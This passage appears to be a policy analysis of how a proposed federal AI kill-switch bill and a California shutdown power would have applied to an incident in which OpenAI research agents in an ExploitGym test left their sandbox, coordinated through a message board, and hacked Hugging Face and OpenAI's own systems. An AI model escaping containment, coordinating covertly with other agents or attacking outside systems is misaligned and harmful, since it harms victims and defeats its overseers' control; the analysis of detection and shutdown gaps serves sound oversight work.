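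About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that only OpenAI staff used. The federal bill, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. OpenAI hasn't published that figure for the research model, but calls it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well qualify.

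The definition of a covered company is less clear. A company must offer "such technology" to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI probably qualifies through the products it sells, and the bill then applies to all its models above the computing threshold. If the test instead applied to each model separately, it would exclude the research model, which had no outside users and presumably no revenue. It would also exclude every commercial model in the year of its release, because a new model has no revenue from the year before, and Congress is unlikely to want that. The bill should state explicitly that it covers all of a qualifying company's models above the threshold.

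The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing), which must take place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once agents had left the sandbox. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers ExploitGym from start to finish.

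Under this exclusion, the bill might have covered agents leaving each other notes in May but not their attack on another company in July, because the message board began in training runs, and training isn't obviously a form of testing. Lawmakers could fix this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

If the bill didn't cover the attack, it also wouldn't have required OpenAI to preserve evidence. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says preserving forensic records is one of the bill's aims, but the text requires a company to preserve its model weights and telemetry only after an order.

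California could instead use its proposed power when there is an imminent danger that the developer can't or won't contain. According to Al Bayan, the state would step in only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. The table applies California's condition to the main dates, again by inference.

| Date | Was an imminent danger apparent? | Was OpenAI containing the agents? | What could officials have known? |
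|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Probably not | No, staff let the run continue | Nothing without a report from OpenAI |
| July 5–7 | Probably not, after the repairs | It appeared so | Nothing without a report from OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Yes, to Hugging Face | No | That an attack was under way, if Hugging Face told them |
| July 19 | Yes, to OpenAI's own systems | Not until responders began stopping the runs | Nothing without a call from OpenAI |
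| July 21 onwards | Much less | Largely, though it was still shutting models down | What OpenAI had announced |

OpenAI's failure to contain its agents would arguably have met California's condition from July 11 to 13, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack and so couldn't contain it. Officials could not have established this at the time. By the time they could have identified OpenAI, the company was already stopping the tests, and the condition probably no longer applied.

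### The published arguments

The posted draft of the federal bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The dates don't support the concern, described in Reason, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The early date may also explain why the exclusion for testing fits the incident so badly.

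Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, still cites the testing incidents as a reason to pass it. In an August interview published by his office, he said that advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". The hacks show why developers need to be able to stop their agents quickly, but they are a poor argument for the bill as written because it might not cover them.

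Adam Thierer's objection that officials couldn't act quickly enough holds for this incident, though late detection would have defeated even a very fast official.

Some security specialists attribute the failure to OpenAI itself. Jake Williams, who advises through the security research firm IANS, argues that the company knew agents were exploiting its package service but didn't add enough monitoring to catch further attempts. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Williams may go too far, since OpenAI rebuilt the service and tightened its restrictions. But his criticism supports rules on monitoring and escalation much more than it supports a shutdown power.

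In May, before the attack, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* for independent testing that doesn't depend on company assurances. More testing of the model's abilities would have done little here, because OpenAI was already testing them when the attack happened. An independent test of the sandbox and the response procedures would have been more relevant.

### If the facts had been different

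If OpenAI had detected the attack at 16:07 UTC on July 11, when an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and responders had taken as long as they did on July 19, they would have begun stopping the runs at 21:41. Agents would already have stolen some credentials, but they didn't gain administrator-level access to a cluster until around midnight or download the private code repositories until July 13. The most important rule in this case is the duty to be able to stop agents quickly, since a 48-hour report wouldn't have been due until the afternoon of July 13.

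A central contact point for victims could also help during an attack. An office that collected victims' evidence and had an emergency contact at each developer might have linked Hugging Face's investigation to OpenAI before July 20.

A shutdown order would have mattered most if the developer had known about the attack and refused to act. California's condition fits that situation well. The federal bill would let officials subpoena documents and testimony and ask the attorney general to sue, but it would still need to cover incidents in tests. A developer that refuses to stop its agents may also refuse to report the attack, so officials would probably depend on a victim, an employee or an embedded evaluator for the first warning.

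The federal bill fits a released model better. Such a model would have outside users, and the exclusion for testing would not cover an attack during ordinary use. Officials might need to choose between suspending a few accounts, disabling one capability and withdrawing the product, and the developer would have a financial reason to delay. An audit before release could reduce the danger, but a graduated shutdown power would be more useful once an attack had begun.

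Lieu's strongest argument comes from a case involving a released model, the June export order against Anthropic. He argues that officials had to improvise because they had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would give them narrower options than a shutdown, but its trigger could still be a problem because weak safeguards alone would not justify an order before the model had done anything wrong.
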